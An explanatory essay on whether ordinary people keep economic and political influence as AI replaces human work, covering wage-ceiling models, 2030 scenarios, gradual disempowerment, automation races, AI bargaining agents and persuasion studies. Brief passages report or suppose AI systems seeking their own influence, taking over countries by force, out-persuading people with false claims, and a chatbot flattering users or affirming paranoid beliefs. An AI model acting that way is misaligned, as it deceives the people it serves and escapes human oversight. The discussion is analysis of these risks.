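# Can individuals shape a future in which AI or large corporations no longer need human work?

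## What economic irrelevance means and where ordinary people's influence comes from

A person is economically irrelevant when their work adds so little to output that no employer or government would lose much without it. Hardly any working adults are today. Some economists take the possibility seriously because AI systems keep taking over tasks that only people could do before, and because much of ordinary people's influence comes from others needing their work. Employers who need staff have to listen to them, and governments that depend on taxes from wages have a reason to keep wage earners healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI systems, or the companies that own them, could produce almost everything without human labor, these incentives would weaken, and it is far from obvious what individuals could do about the consequences.

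Economic irrelevance differs from unemployment and poverty because it depends on what others would lose if a person stopped working. A nurse who loses her job in a town short of nurses is unemployed, but the hospitals there still need her. A man whose employer keeps him on only because he earns a few cents an hour, or because the law forbids firing him, has a job but is economically irrelevant. Garment workers can be very poor even though an entire export industry would stop without them, while a retired shareholder can live well even though no firm needs his work. People whose work others need have leverage, the ability to change what another party does by giving or withholding something it needs. A person could have a job from a public scheme and a monthly check that keeps them out of poverty, and still have no leverage.

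### The ceiling on wages

In *We Won’t be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out the economics of such a future from two premises. The first is that the world develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to turn raw computing power into every kind of useful work. Each kind of work can then be done with a finite amount of computing. The second is that the stock of computing grows without limit. In *Discussion*, their formal comment on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise the definition because it makes a rigorous argument possible. Restrepo discloses that since May 2025 he has sat on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models.

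Suppose, using invented numbers, that the computing needed to replicate an hour of a translator's work costs 50 cents. No client will pay her 60 cents for that hour, because the client can buy the same work for 50. Her wage can't rise above 50 cents an hour, however well trained she is, and even if the contract she is translating is worth millions to the client. Before AI, she could charge more because few people could do the job, but she loses that premium once AI can do it too.

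Comparative advantage keeps the translator employed, but she still can't earn more per hour than the 50 cents that the computing to replace her would cost. The textbook principle is that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, because each should do what it gives up least to do. Computing is scarce, so whatever is used for translation is not available for designing drugs. If she offers to work for 45 cents an hour, the client hires her and frees 50 cents' worth of computing for something else. If replicating an hour of bookkeeping costs only 25 cents, she should translate rather than keep books, because translating saves more computing.

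Restrepo argues that people could not grow rich by keeping whole sectors to themselves and trading with the machines. He distinguishes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work is work the economy cannot keep growing without, unless its price rises without limit. His examples include energy, food, logistics, science and national security. Supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, hospitality, design and judicial work, can stay at a fixed quantity while everything else expands. If people kept half the bottleneck work, their half would stay the same size while the machines' half expanded, and growth would stall until somebody put computing into the human half as well. Computing therefore ends up in all bottleneck work. Supplementary work may remain human indefinitely, but it pays less than the ceiling, because somebody would automate it if it paid more.

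With a single type of worker and no supplementary work, the result fits on one line:

output = A × (Q + C × H)

Q is the stock of computing, H the number of workers, C the computing needed to replicate one worker, and A the output from one unit of computing. The wage is A × C, which does not change as Q grows. The labor share, the fraction of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital, is C × H divided by (Q + C × H). If the workforce is equivalent to 100 units of computing and machines supply another 100, labor gets half of income. If machines supply 9,900, labor gets 1 percent, at the same wage. As Q keeps growing, the labor share approaches zero.

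AGI also changes workers' leverage, meaning how much output would be lost if they stopped working. In the economy before AGI, labor and capital multiply each other. Under the textbook multiplicative formula with a labor share of 60 percent, output falls by about a third if half the workforce stays home, and to nothing if everyone does. Workers as a whole can therefore threaten far more of output than the 60 percent they are paid. In Restrepo's AGI economy, labor and computing add together instead, so if labor's share is 1 percent and every worker goes on strike, output falls by 1 percent. The chapter's title refers to this contrast between today's economy, which would collapse if half of us stopped working, and the AGI world, where we would not be missed.

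Although human work becomes economically irrelevant in this model, Restrepo proves that total wages are at least as high after AGI as before it, provided computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. Any representative group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce, so a competitive economy that employs them elsewhere must be getting at least that much from them. In bargaining terms, the zone is their outside option, meaning what they get if no agreement is reached. Some workers, such as translators, could therefore end up earning 50 cents an hour in today's purchasing power, but not everyone could unless something else is scarce. Land and energy might be, and people in the zone would need both and have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo concedes that the proof fails in that case. He thinks the damage would be limited, since AGI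 would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and since people own the land as well as their labor. But land ownership is very unequal, and tenants would not benefit from higher rents.

Restrepo's chapter gives no dates for these changes, but it puts all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains therefore still have at least several thousand times the computing capacity of the machines. By this crude count, the computing stock would have to double some 20 to 30 times to bring labor's share down to 1 percent, which would take two or three decades even if it doubled every year. One occupation can hit its ceiling much sooner, and how suddenly depends on what is holding automation back. If computing is scarce, machines take over tasks one at a time and pay adjusts smoothly. But pay can drop overnight if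 automation was waiting on the right algorithm and someone finds it, because the workers have no other task left to move to.

The premise most open to dispute is that *everything* can be replicated. Restrepo treats the "human touch" as something that takes extra computing to replicate, and he doubts that anyone would insist on a human therapist when a system as good as the best in the world is available at any hour. Plenty of people might, at least for some things. A friend's company or a verdict from a jury of one's peers is valuable partly because a person provides it, and no amount of computing can supply that. Nobody knows how much more of such things people would want as they got richer. If they kept wanting more, the work would be a bottleneck that machines couldn't relieve, and its wages would keep rising. If they wanted only a fixed amount, Restrepo's conclusion would still hold.

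### What people can give or withhold

Work is only one source of influence. The table lists the main sources and marks which depend on being needed as a worker.

| Source | What the other side stands to lose | Does it depend on being needed as a worker? |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Output | Yes |
| Military service | Soldiers | Yes, with the army as the employer |
| Taxes | Revenue | Mostly, where the state taxes wages |
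| Spending | Sales | Indirectly, since most people spend what they earn |
| Votes | Office | Not in law |
| Ownership | Capital, and control of a company | No, though most people buy assets out of wages |
| Land and permits | Sites, water, power lines, time | No |
| Speech | Reputation, secrecy | No |
| Inside positions | Skills, knowledge, a signature | Yes for employees, no for directors whose seat rests on law |

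Spending may give ordinary people less influence than is usually assumed. In an economy like Restrepo's, most income goes to the owners of computing, who can buy from one another. This weakens the common argument that companies will never let the public go broke because they will always need customers. If a government or a company pays everyone else an allowance, the recipients can still choose between shops, but they can't put pressure on whoever sets the allowance by withholding money that came from there.

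The main disagreement is about the table's entries marked "no". A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, and a landowner can refuse to sell without being useful to anyone. On paper, economically irrelevant people would therefore keep several strong sources of influence. The pessimistic reply is that rights like these hold only as long as the people running the state have reasons to honor them, and that the need for workers, soldiers and taxpayers has been a large part of those reasons. Two ideas build on this reply: gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through many small replacements of people by AI, and the intelligence curse, the claim that governments and companies living on income from AI will stop investing in people. Testing the reply requires looking beyond the table to cases in which people lost one source of influence and had to rely on the others.

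Most discussion of "people losing their influence" skips the difference between one person and a group. In a competitive labor market, an employer pays an ordinary worker roughly the value she adds. If she quits, the firm loses her output, saves a wage of about the same size, and bears the cost of finding a replacement. So a single cashier or translator already has almost no leverage from work. Workers have leverage when everyone who can do the job acts together, because the employer then has nobody else to hire. Cheap computing removes that leverage because it always gives the employer an alternative to hiring them.

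Groups face the collective action problem, in which each person does better by not contributing, although all would be better off if all contributed. A striker loses pay whether or not the strike succeeds, and a voter in an electorate of millions almost never decides the result. Most of what one person can achieve therefore comes from getting a group to act when it otherwise would not have. The exceptions are people in unusual positions, such as a landowner with the one parcel a project needs, a board member whose vote breaks a tie, or an engineer who knows something that nobody else in the company knows. Such positions can matter a great deal, but very few people hold one at the right moment.

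### Three scenarios for 2030

Restrepo describes where an economy ends up. The most detailed analysis of the next few years is *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic's research institute, which has an obvious interest in the subject. It uses a model of the US economy to turn assumptions about AI into paths for output, wages and employment up to 2030. It assigns no probabilities to its three scenarios. The top rows of the table show the assumptions, and the bottom rows show the results.

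| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI does the task | about 35% | about 57% | more than double |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
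| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labor share (60% at the start) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the substantial scenario, AI does 12 percent of the economy's work (40 percent of 30 percent). Three quarters of that, or 9 percent, replaces workers, and new human tasks make up for a quarter of the loss, so a little under 7 percent of the wage bill passes to capital. The work that people still do becomes scarce compared with the work machines do, and buyers spend more on it, which returns about 2 percent to labor. Rising demand for capital also makes it more expensive, which takes another 1.5 percent from labor. On balance, the labor share drops by roughly 6 percent of its starting value, from 60 percent to about 56 percent. Korinek and colleagues point out that a drop of four points in four years is only slightly less than the whole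 decline in the US labor share over the four decades after 1980.

In the extreme scenario, total labor income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Pay in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62 percent of employment) is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, and nearly 18 percent of those workers are unemployed. Workers in other occupations earn about a third more, because a richer economy needs more builders and electricians and has no machines to replace them.

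That last result depends on the assumption that robotics will not advance rapidly, which is largely why the paper stops at 2030. Even its extreme case is therefore far from economic irrelevance: workers still receive 45 percent of income, and more than a third of the workforce is in greater demand than ever. The result for electricians should not offer much reassurance to readers who expect capable robots soon.

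The other assumptions affect wages a lot and the labor share less. The least certain is how readily the economy supplies new capital when returns rise. Moving from a sluggish response to a perfectly elastic one raises the extreme scenario's labor share from 41.2 to 49.1 percent, and the average wage from 9 percent below the path without AI to 30 percent above it. The speed at which pay adjusts determines who bears the losses. If wages in cognitive jobs adjust at once, they fall by 42 percent and hardly anyone is out of work. If they barely move, 24 percent of those workers are unemployed. In a worse combination, AI spreads widely, replaces people nine times out of ten and creates no new tasks, while the supply of capital responds sluggishly. GDP is then 7 percent higher, and fully compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain.

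Economists including Restrepo read a draft of the study, and some had objections. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public version, lists those that remain open. Some reviewers doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one argued that the model underestimates how far AI could speed up technical progress. The model also leaves out policy responses, so its results don't reflect anything voters or governments might do about a falling labor share.

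The two works appear to contradict each other. Korinek and colleagues write that in standard models all the gains eventually go to wages, since people can always build more machines, while in Restrepo's model labor's share goes to zero. They can both be right under their own assumptions. In the standard models, some work remains that only people can do, so more machines make people scarcer and better paid. Restrepo assumes that no such work remains. The long-run argument depends almost entirely on which assumption holds, and we can't determine that from 2026 data.

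### What the figures show so far

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines the labor share as the percentage of output that goes to workers as compensation. Its preliminary figure for the third quarter of 2026 is 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The bureau had earlier put the second quarter at 52.8 percent and has presumably revised that number upward since, so differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to read much into. The long-term decline is clear, since the share was 65 percent in the early 1950s, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed.

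The BLS figure of 53.0 doesn't show that the United States has already gone past "substantial" in the scenario table. The model's 60 percent is a conventional figure for the whole economy, while the BLS series covers only nonfarm business, as the title of FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) indicates. One can roughly compare the speed of decline. The BLS share fell by 1.6 percent of its value in the year to the third quarter, against an average of about 0.3 percent a year since the early 1950s. The substantial scenario requires a fall of close to 2 percent a year.

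AI probably explains only a small part of the decline in labor's share. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the move of manufacturing abroad, with automation and "potentially" AI as more recent causes. The Anthropic model allows a cruder check. It assumes that in mid-2026 AI can affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks and actually performs a tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of all work. Even if nine tenths of that use replaced workers outright, only about 1.3 percent of the wage bill would have passed to capital since 2024. The BLS share fell by about 2.8 percent in the two years to the third quarter of 2026, so even on that aggressive assumption, more than half of the drop needs another explanation. This is only a rough bound, because the estimate of AI use is presented as conservative and the two measures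 cover different parts of the economy.

Evidence that AI has affected total employment is weak. Korinek and colleagues call the labor market effects in the macroeconomic data so far "relatively muted", although measured AI use has grown fast, and they describe the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed. Hours worked in nonfarm business rose at an annual rate of 0.1 percent in the third quarter while output rose 3.7 percent, which is consistent with firms learning to grow without hiring but also with an ordinary good quarter for productivity. The Tribune reports that in September employers had 7.5 million openings, layoffs were little changed at 1.6 million, and quits, which usually mean that people expect to find another job, rose to 3.4 million.

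Economic irrelevance is therefore still only a scenario. American workers receive more than half of what nonfarm business produces, and a general strike would stop the country within days. The muted figures are consistent both with a future in which AI's effects stay small and with the first years of something much larger, since the three scenarios barely differ before 2028. Workers who wanted to use their current leverage would have to act before employment statistics could distinguish between the scenarios.

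## How people could lose influence without anyone choosing it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control to AI slowly, whereas most accounts involve a sudden event, such as a coup or a machine that turns on its makers. In this scenario, firms, governments and audiences replace people with AI one role at a time, for ordinary reasons such as cost and speed, until people have little say over the systems they live in. Nobody has to plan this, and it could happen even if every AI system involved does what its owner asks. If the argument is right, decisions that each made sense to the people making them could lead to a future that almost nobody wants.

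### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. The economy, the state and culture broadly give people what they want at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways: explicitly, through acts such as voting, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
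4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a loss of influence in one can cause losses in the others.
6. If all of them drift in the same direction, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

Most of the argument depends on the distinction between explicit and implicit influence. Citizens use explicit influence when they vote out a government that wants a war. Soldiers have implicit influence when a government drops its war plans because too few of them would fight, even if none of them protests. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence does more to keep institutions in line with people's interests, and that people underrate it because they have never seen a society without it.

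The best historical support for this comes from the state. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that governments' need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers pushed them toward more inclusive institutions. Even a dictator has to keep his police and army on his side, because they can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove that constraint. But being needed has often not protected people. Cotton planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved people and took their work by force. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies reliant on human work have committed atrocities. They claim only that such societies eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic human needs, whereas an automated one might carry on.

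The paper's argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them on, so a custom that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can write and spread ideas without this limit. The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out something like Sydney in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and people helped spread it, so it is weak evidence that culture could escape human control.

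The three systems can keep each other in check, as when the state regulates companies or public opinion restrains the state, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also do damage. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to influence both laws and attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing workers have a similar reason to lobby for light regulation. Fixing a problem in one system can also move it to another. For example, an allowance funded by taxes on AI profits would let people buy things again but give the state leverage over citizens whose own taxes it no longer needs.

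This part of the argument is less conclusive than it looks. Harm can spread from one system to another because they influence each other, but a correction could spread just as well through the same links, and the systems start out in reasonable shape. The paper's reason for expecting harm is that all three systems face the same pressure at once, because companies, governments and individuals each gain something by handing more work to AI.

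Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but decide less and less of what happens. The paper's comparison is with Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more productive than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In the absolute case, people can no longer secure basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains people rely on. Entertainment could then be nearly free while housing and food were unaffordable. Restrepo's proof that total wages do not fall does not cover this case. Relative disempowerment needs far weaker assumptions than absolute disempowerment. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher quoted in the paper, puts the chance that a gradual handover ends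 in human extinction at 50 percent, but this is a personal judgment that no model supports.

The worry predates *Gradual Disempowerment*. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) argued that competition makes people sacrifice whatever they value for an advantage, because those who refuse lose to those who don't. In *Ascended Economy* (2016), he imagined automated corporations trading with each other until they form whole sectors that don't need people. Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes society better at achieving whatever it can measure. For example, a company can measure clicks more easily than whether its customers are glad they clicked. Christiano also warned that training could produce systems that seek to expand their own influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds the idea of implicit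 influence and the claim that when people lose influence in one system, they lose more of it in others.

### Why ten firms can all do what none of them wants

Competition is the paper's main reason for doubting that people would stop once they saw where things were going. Suppose ten firms of equal size share a market. A firm that automates saves 10 in wages. The workers it lays off then spend less, so the owners of each firm, including the one that automated, lose 1.5 from lower sales.

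| Other firms that automate | Result for a firm that holds back | Result for a firm that automates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +8.5 |
| 5 | −7.5 | +1 |
| 9 | −13.5 | −5 |

Automating leaves a firm 8.5 better off in every row of the table. All ten therefore automate, and each ends at −5, although each would have ended at 0 if none had automated. Even if the owners all sincerely want to keep their workers and tell each other so, the payoffs stay the same. This is the collective action problem that strikers and voters face, but here the owners face it too.

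Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, work out the general case. If *s* is the saving from automating a job, *ℓ* the spending that disappears with it, and *N* the number of equal firms, then

gain to the firm = s − ℓ/N

gain to all the owners together = s − ℓ

With the numbers above, the firm gains 10 − 15/10 = 8.5 and the owners as a group lose 5. The formula assumes that every job is equally easy to automate. When each further job is harder to automate than the last, firms stop short of full automation but still automate more jobs than their owners would choose together. For one illustrative set of values, firms in a very competitive market automate twice as many.

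Binding rules can change the result. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favor a tax on each automated job equal to the damage it does to other firms, which in the example is nine times 1.5, or 13.5. In the table's all-or-nothing choice, any tax above 8.5 would stop every firm from automating. A basic income would not stop them, because it adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not it automates. A tax on profits reduces the 8.5 gain but still leaves automating more profitable than holding back. Giving a firm's workers a share of its profits narrows the gap, since they spend some of the money in the same market, but doesn't close it.

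A rule that leaves some firms out is much weaker. If seven of the ten bind themselves not to automate, they end at −4.5 each, barely better than the −5 they would get without the agreement, while the three outsiders make 5.5 each. If only six join, they end at −6 and would do better to scrap the agreement. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same problem between countries, because if some give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least say.

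The firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* choose only once, but repeated play could also change the result. Suppose the payoffs recur every year and firms agree not to automate, but the first breach leads everyone else to automate permanently. The firm that automates first gains 8.5 in the first year and loses 5 in every later year. Holding back is then worthwhile if the firm values next year's profit at 63 percent or more of this year's, which most healthy firms do. If rivals take three years to notice and respond, the figure rises to 86 percent, which many firms would still meet. Voluntary restraint is therefore more feasible than in the one-time game. But it requires that competitors can see who is automating, that the first firm to automate can't drive the others out before they respond, and that no newcomer without a workforce to protect enters the market. Antitrust law might also forbid the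 agreement.

Having fewer firms helps because each one bears more of the damage it causes. A single owner of all ten firms would lose 15 to gain 10, and so would not automate. If there were two firms, each would bear 7.5 of the damage from its own automation, less than the 10 it saved, so both would still automate. If the saving were 4 instead of 10, three firms would hold back, but four would automate. Mergers could therefore slow the race to automate, but they would do little to preserve ordinary people's influence because they would leave everyone else dependent on one or two companies.

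The weakest part of the example is the 1.5, which depends on nobody replacing the spending of the workers who lost their jobs. If the owners of automated firms buy enough from one another, automation costs other owners little and they may all come out ahead. The workers still lose, but the owners then have no shared wish to stop. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that spending by owners does not eliminate the problem, and they note that laid-off workers in the past have suffered large and lasting losses of income. They also show that the problem reverses, and firms automate too little, if displaced workers move into better-paid jobs. They did not measure which case holds for AI. The example shows only that shared wishes may not decide the result, and whether they do in a particular industry depends on numbers that nobody has yet.

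### Objections from ownership, law and time

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, has made the most detailed objections to the idea of gradual disempowerment. He finds it convincing mainly if AI systems don't do what their owners want, or if a few people use them to take power from everyone else. Otherwise, he argues, people will own the AI systems and receive the income. They won't need to understand a fast-moving economy, because they can have AI advisers invest for them, much as investors today give their money to venture capitalists.

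Kulveit has replied that it's hard to own a fair share of an economy while it is being transformed. OpenAI and Anthropic grew enormously valuable while most Americans had no legal way to buy their shares. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. People also don't always control income collected in their name. The British tax authority collects revenue on behalf of the King, who has almost no say in how the government spends it.

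Davidson's side fairly answers the point about shares by saying that such barriers keep out AI systems at least as much as people, and favor the humans with access to the best investments. That makes an AI takeover less likely but does little for people without that access. If the owners of a few companies keep control and everyone else loses it, most individuals are disempowered even though humanity as a whole is not. Who would own those companies therefore matters more to the ordinary person than whether the owners are human.

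Another objection is that law protects the weak, as courts already protect people who are too old or ill to work. Kulveit's side replies that rights need a state willing to enforce them, and that people living on investments or public payments have more to lose if enforcement stops, because they have no wages to fall back on and may go hungry. Davidson points out that property already depends completely on the state. Both can be right, because property owners who work also depend on the state but would be hurt less if it failed them. Whether governments that don't need their citizens' work stop protecting them is an empirical question, and oil states offer the closest test.

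Davidson also doubts that the people in charge would lose control without noticing. If government AI systems started to serve the bureaucracy instead of elected leaders, Davidson would expect those leaders to see it coming and change the systems' goals, since slow change should leave plenty of time. Defenders of the argument answer that leaders may see it coming and accept it. A ruler might settle for a century of wealth and power, after which his AI systems would be free to pursue their own goals, and his rivals would feel pressure to make the same bargain to keep up. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would still have to agree on how to divide the gains.

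Kulveit also uses the British monarchy again as an example, because the king kept his titles but lost his power. The comparison helps the critics more than him. Parliament fought Charles I and had him beheaded, and James II fled the country after an invasion. Later kings gave up power peacefully partly because they knew what had happened to Charles and James. A closer parallel would be AI systems taking over a few countries by force, and the others then surrendering.

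Davidson's case is therefore fairly strong for presidents and chief executives, who would notice a threat to their own power and have the means to respond. It's much weaker for cashiers or translators, who may have years to respond but lose leverage as those years pass.

### AI agents that bargain for individuals

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier proposes using AI to strengthen individuals. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbor could settle their conflict by a private deal if bargaining took no time or money. In practice, finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing the result takes too much of both, so governments impose crude rules instead. Krier expects AI to greatly reduce the time and money needed by giving each person an agent that knows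 their preferences and negotiates for them around the clock.

In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent quotes a price for the diesel fumes, and the truck's agent either pays or chooses another street. In another, a factory's owner wants to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price. To discourage exaggeration, homeowners who face a developer could each privately enter the lowest sum they would accept. Software would combine these sums into one offer, and every homeowner would receive the same price if the deal went through. Krier would have governments or charities pay for basic agents for the poor, as they pay for public defenders.

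If this worked, it would greatly reduce the collective action problem, because organizing through the agents would take almost no effort. Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates among their remedies.

But an agent can only bargain with what its owner has. Even a brilliant negotiator can't get a translator 60 cents for an hour's work that a machine does for 50. The residents in Krier's example can name a price only if the law gives them a right to clean air. If the factory has a right to pollute, they must pay it to stop. Krier acknowledges that who starts with which right is a political choice, and that a poor farmer may sell his rights cheaply because he needs cash. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an essay that supports bargaining at scale, also notes that Coase's theorem alone does not address fair distribution. Agents would help people use the rights they have, but would do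 much less for people who depend on someone else's goodwill.

Another problem is that Krier relies on the state to enforce contracts, but no one can force a government to keep its own promises. He hopes that public records of every deal and automated audits would make abuse too embarrassing or risky. These might restrain a government that fears voters or judges, but probably not one that doesn't.

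Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas ask whether bargaining could stop the ten firms from automating too much, including when every worker has an AI agent. If the agents win severance pay, automating becomes less profitable and firms do less of it. They still automate too much, because the lost sales fall mostly on the nine other firms, which are not part of the deal. An agreement among all the firms would cover those losses, but each firm gains by breaking it. Krier could answer that a court would enforce the agreement. The agents would then have negotiated a binding rule, which does solve the problem. The disagreement is about whether everyone affected would sign. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a test of whether self-interested AI agents can cooperate in a bargaining task by writing their own contracts, a use of contracts it describes as largely unexplored.

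Easier bargaining would not necessarily favor the smaller party. An AI system that learns what a resident or a local manager knows can pass it to headquarters, which can then do without that person. This possibility weakens Krier's argument that central planners fail because they lack knowledge that only people on the spot have.

### Persuasion and reliance on chatbots

Krier's proposal also assumes that people know what they want and that their agents stay loyal to it. Other AI systems will try to change people's minds, and they appear to be good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. Several of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

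In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something neutral. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win a £1,000 prize. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 8.2 points more than ordinary participants did.

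AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, AI had no advantage over debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with the unrestricted AI contained about 37 checkable claims, compared with 12 for the restricted version. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners were almost entirely unable to tell when a persuader was making false claims.

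Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether AI could change what people do as well as what they say. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers from a firm that had collected for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

But the effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising chats, neither AI nor the human fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new donation. So a single chat does little lasting damage to anyone's judgment. A system that people talk to every day could do more, but this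 study did not test that. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and many people would not sit through 14 minutes of political argument with a chatbot.

It isn't clear whom such persuasion would favor. A small charity could afford an AI advocate better than any person it could hire, but a large company could run millions of conversations. Even if everyone had the same access, the models' developers would still decide which positions their systems will argue for. Personal agents might restore some balance, because an agent could check 37 claims as quickly as another system produces them. No experiment in the study gave the listener an AI adviser, though that comparison would matter most for Krier's proposal.

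People may also hand over their judgment without anyone trying to take it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest for signs that the user might form false beliefs, adopt the chatbot's moral judgments or let it make personal decisions. The stronger model's rating was within one level of a human's in over 95 percent of test cases, but that is a loose standard because the scale has only four levels.

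Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or roughly one in 1,300. In such cases the chatbot might agree with a user that his family and the police were conspiring against him. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of all use. These figures measure the potential for harm. Signs that a user had acted on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs of an action the user regretted in 0.018 percent. Some users sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot had written, then came back to say that it hadn't sounded like them. The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report a regret.

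Most of these users asked for the answers they got, such as whether they were right, what to text back, or whether to leave. Sharma and colleagues also found that conversations with moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Such conversations became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed over that time.

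This is a problem for Krier's prediction that competition will eliminate disloyal agents because users can switch very easily. That works when users can tell that an agent is serving them badly. If they prefer an agent that flatters them and can't tell its true claims from its false ones, competition will favor it over a more loyal one. The evidence is indirect, since Claude was a general chatbot and not a negotiator with a duty to its user. Users can also judge an agent that negotiates a phone bill more easily than one that gives marriage advice, because they can see the price.

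### When less control is harmful, and when it is permanent

Losing control over something is not always harmful. Sharma and colleagues mention sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS, and who are no worse off. Kulveit and colleagues concede that a culture in which AI produces most of the books and companions is "not obviously bad in and of itself". Davidson goes further and thinks it would be a mistake *not* to hand decisions to AI systems that are more competent and better motivated than the officials who make them now. Human control has led to many wars and famines, so anyone who wants to keep it for its own sake needs to explain why it is valuable.

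Kulveit responds by asking whom such systems would serve. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, elected politicians end up signing whatever the systems put in front of them. If the systems serve the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship. Neither outcome requires the AI to malfunction. Systems could also answer to courts and legislatures, so the reply doesn't show that every handover is bad. But it does show that a description of "well-behaved AI" must also specify whose instructions count when people disagree.

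A more general reason to keep some control is that people make mistakes and change their minds. Someone who is content with how AI runs her city today may not be in ten years, and she would then need a way to change it. Being able to reverse such arrangements therefore matters more than how many decisions people make themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. By that standard, delegating even a great many tasks to AI is not permanent disempowerment as long as people can still change the goals and rules and take back authority.

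Lock-in is a state of affairs that is very hard or impossible to reverse. It occurs when every remaining way to undo a change needs the consent of those who benefit from it. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights can switch back next year. A government that has replaced its tax inspectors with AI can hire new ones, though this gets harder once nobody has trained as an inspector for two decades. But if a country's police and army are mostly automated, citizens who want to reverse that may face the very forces they want to disband, with no soldiers who might refuse to fire.

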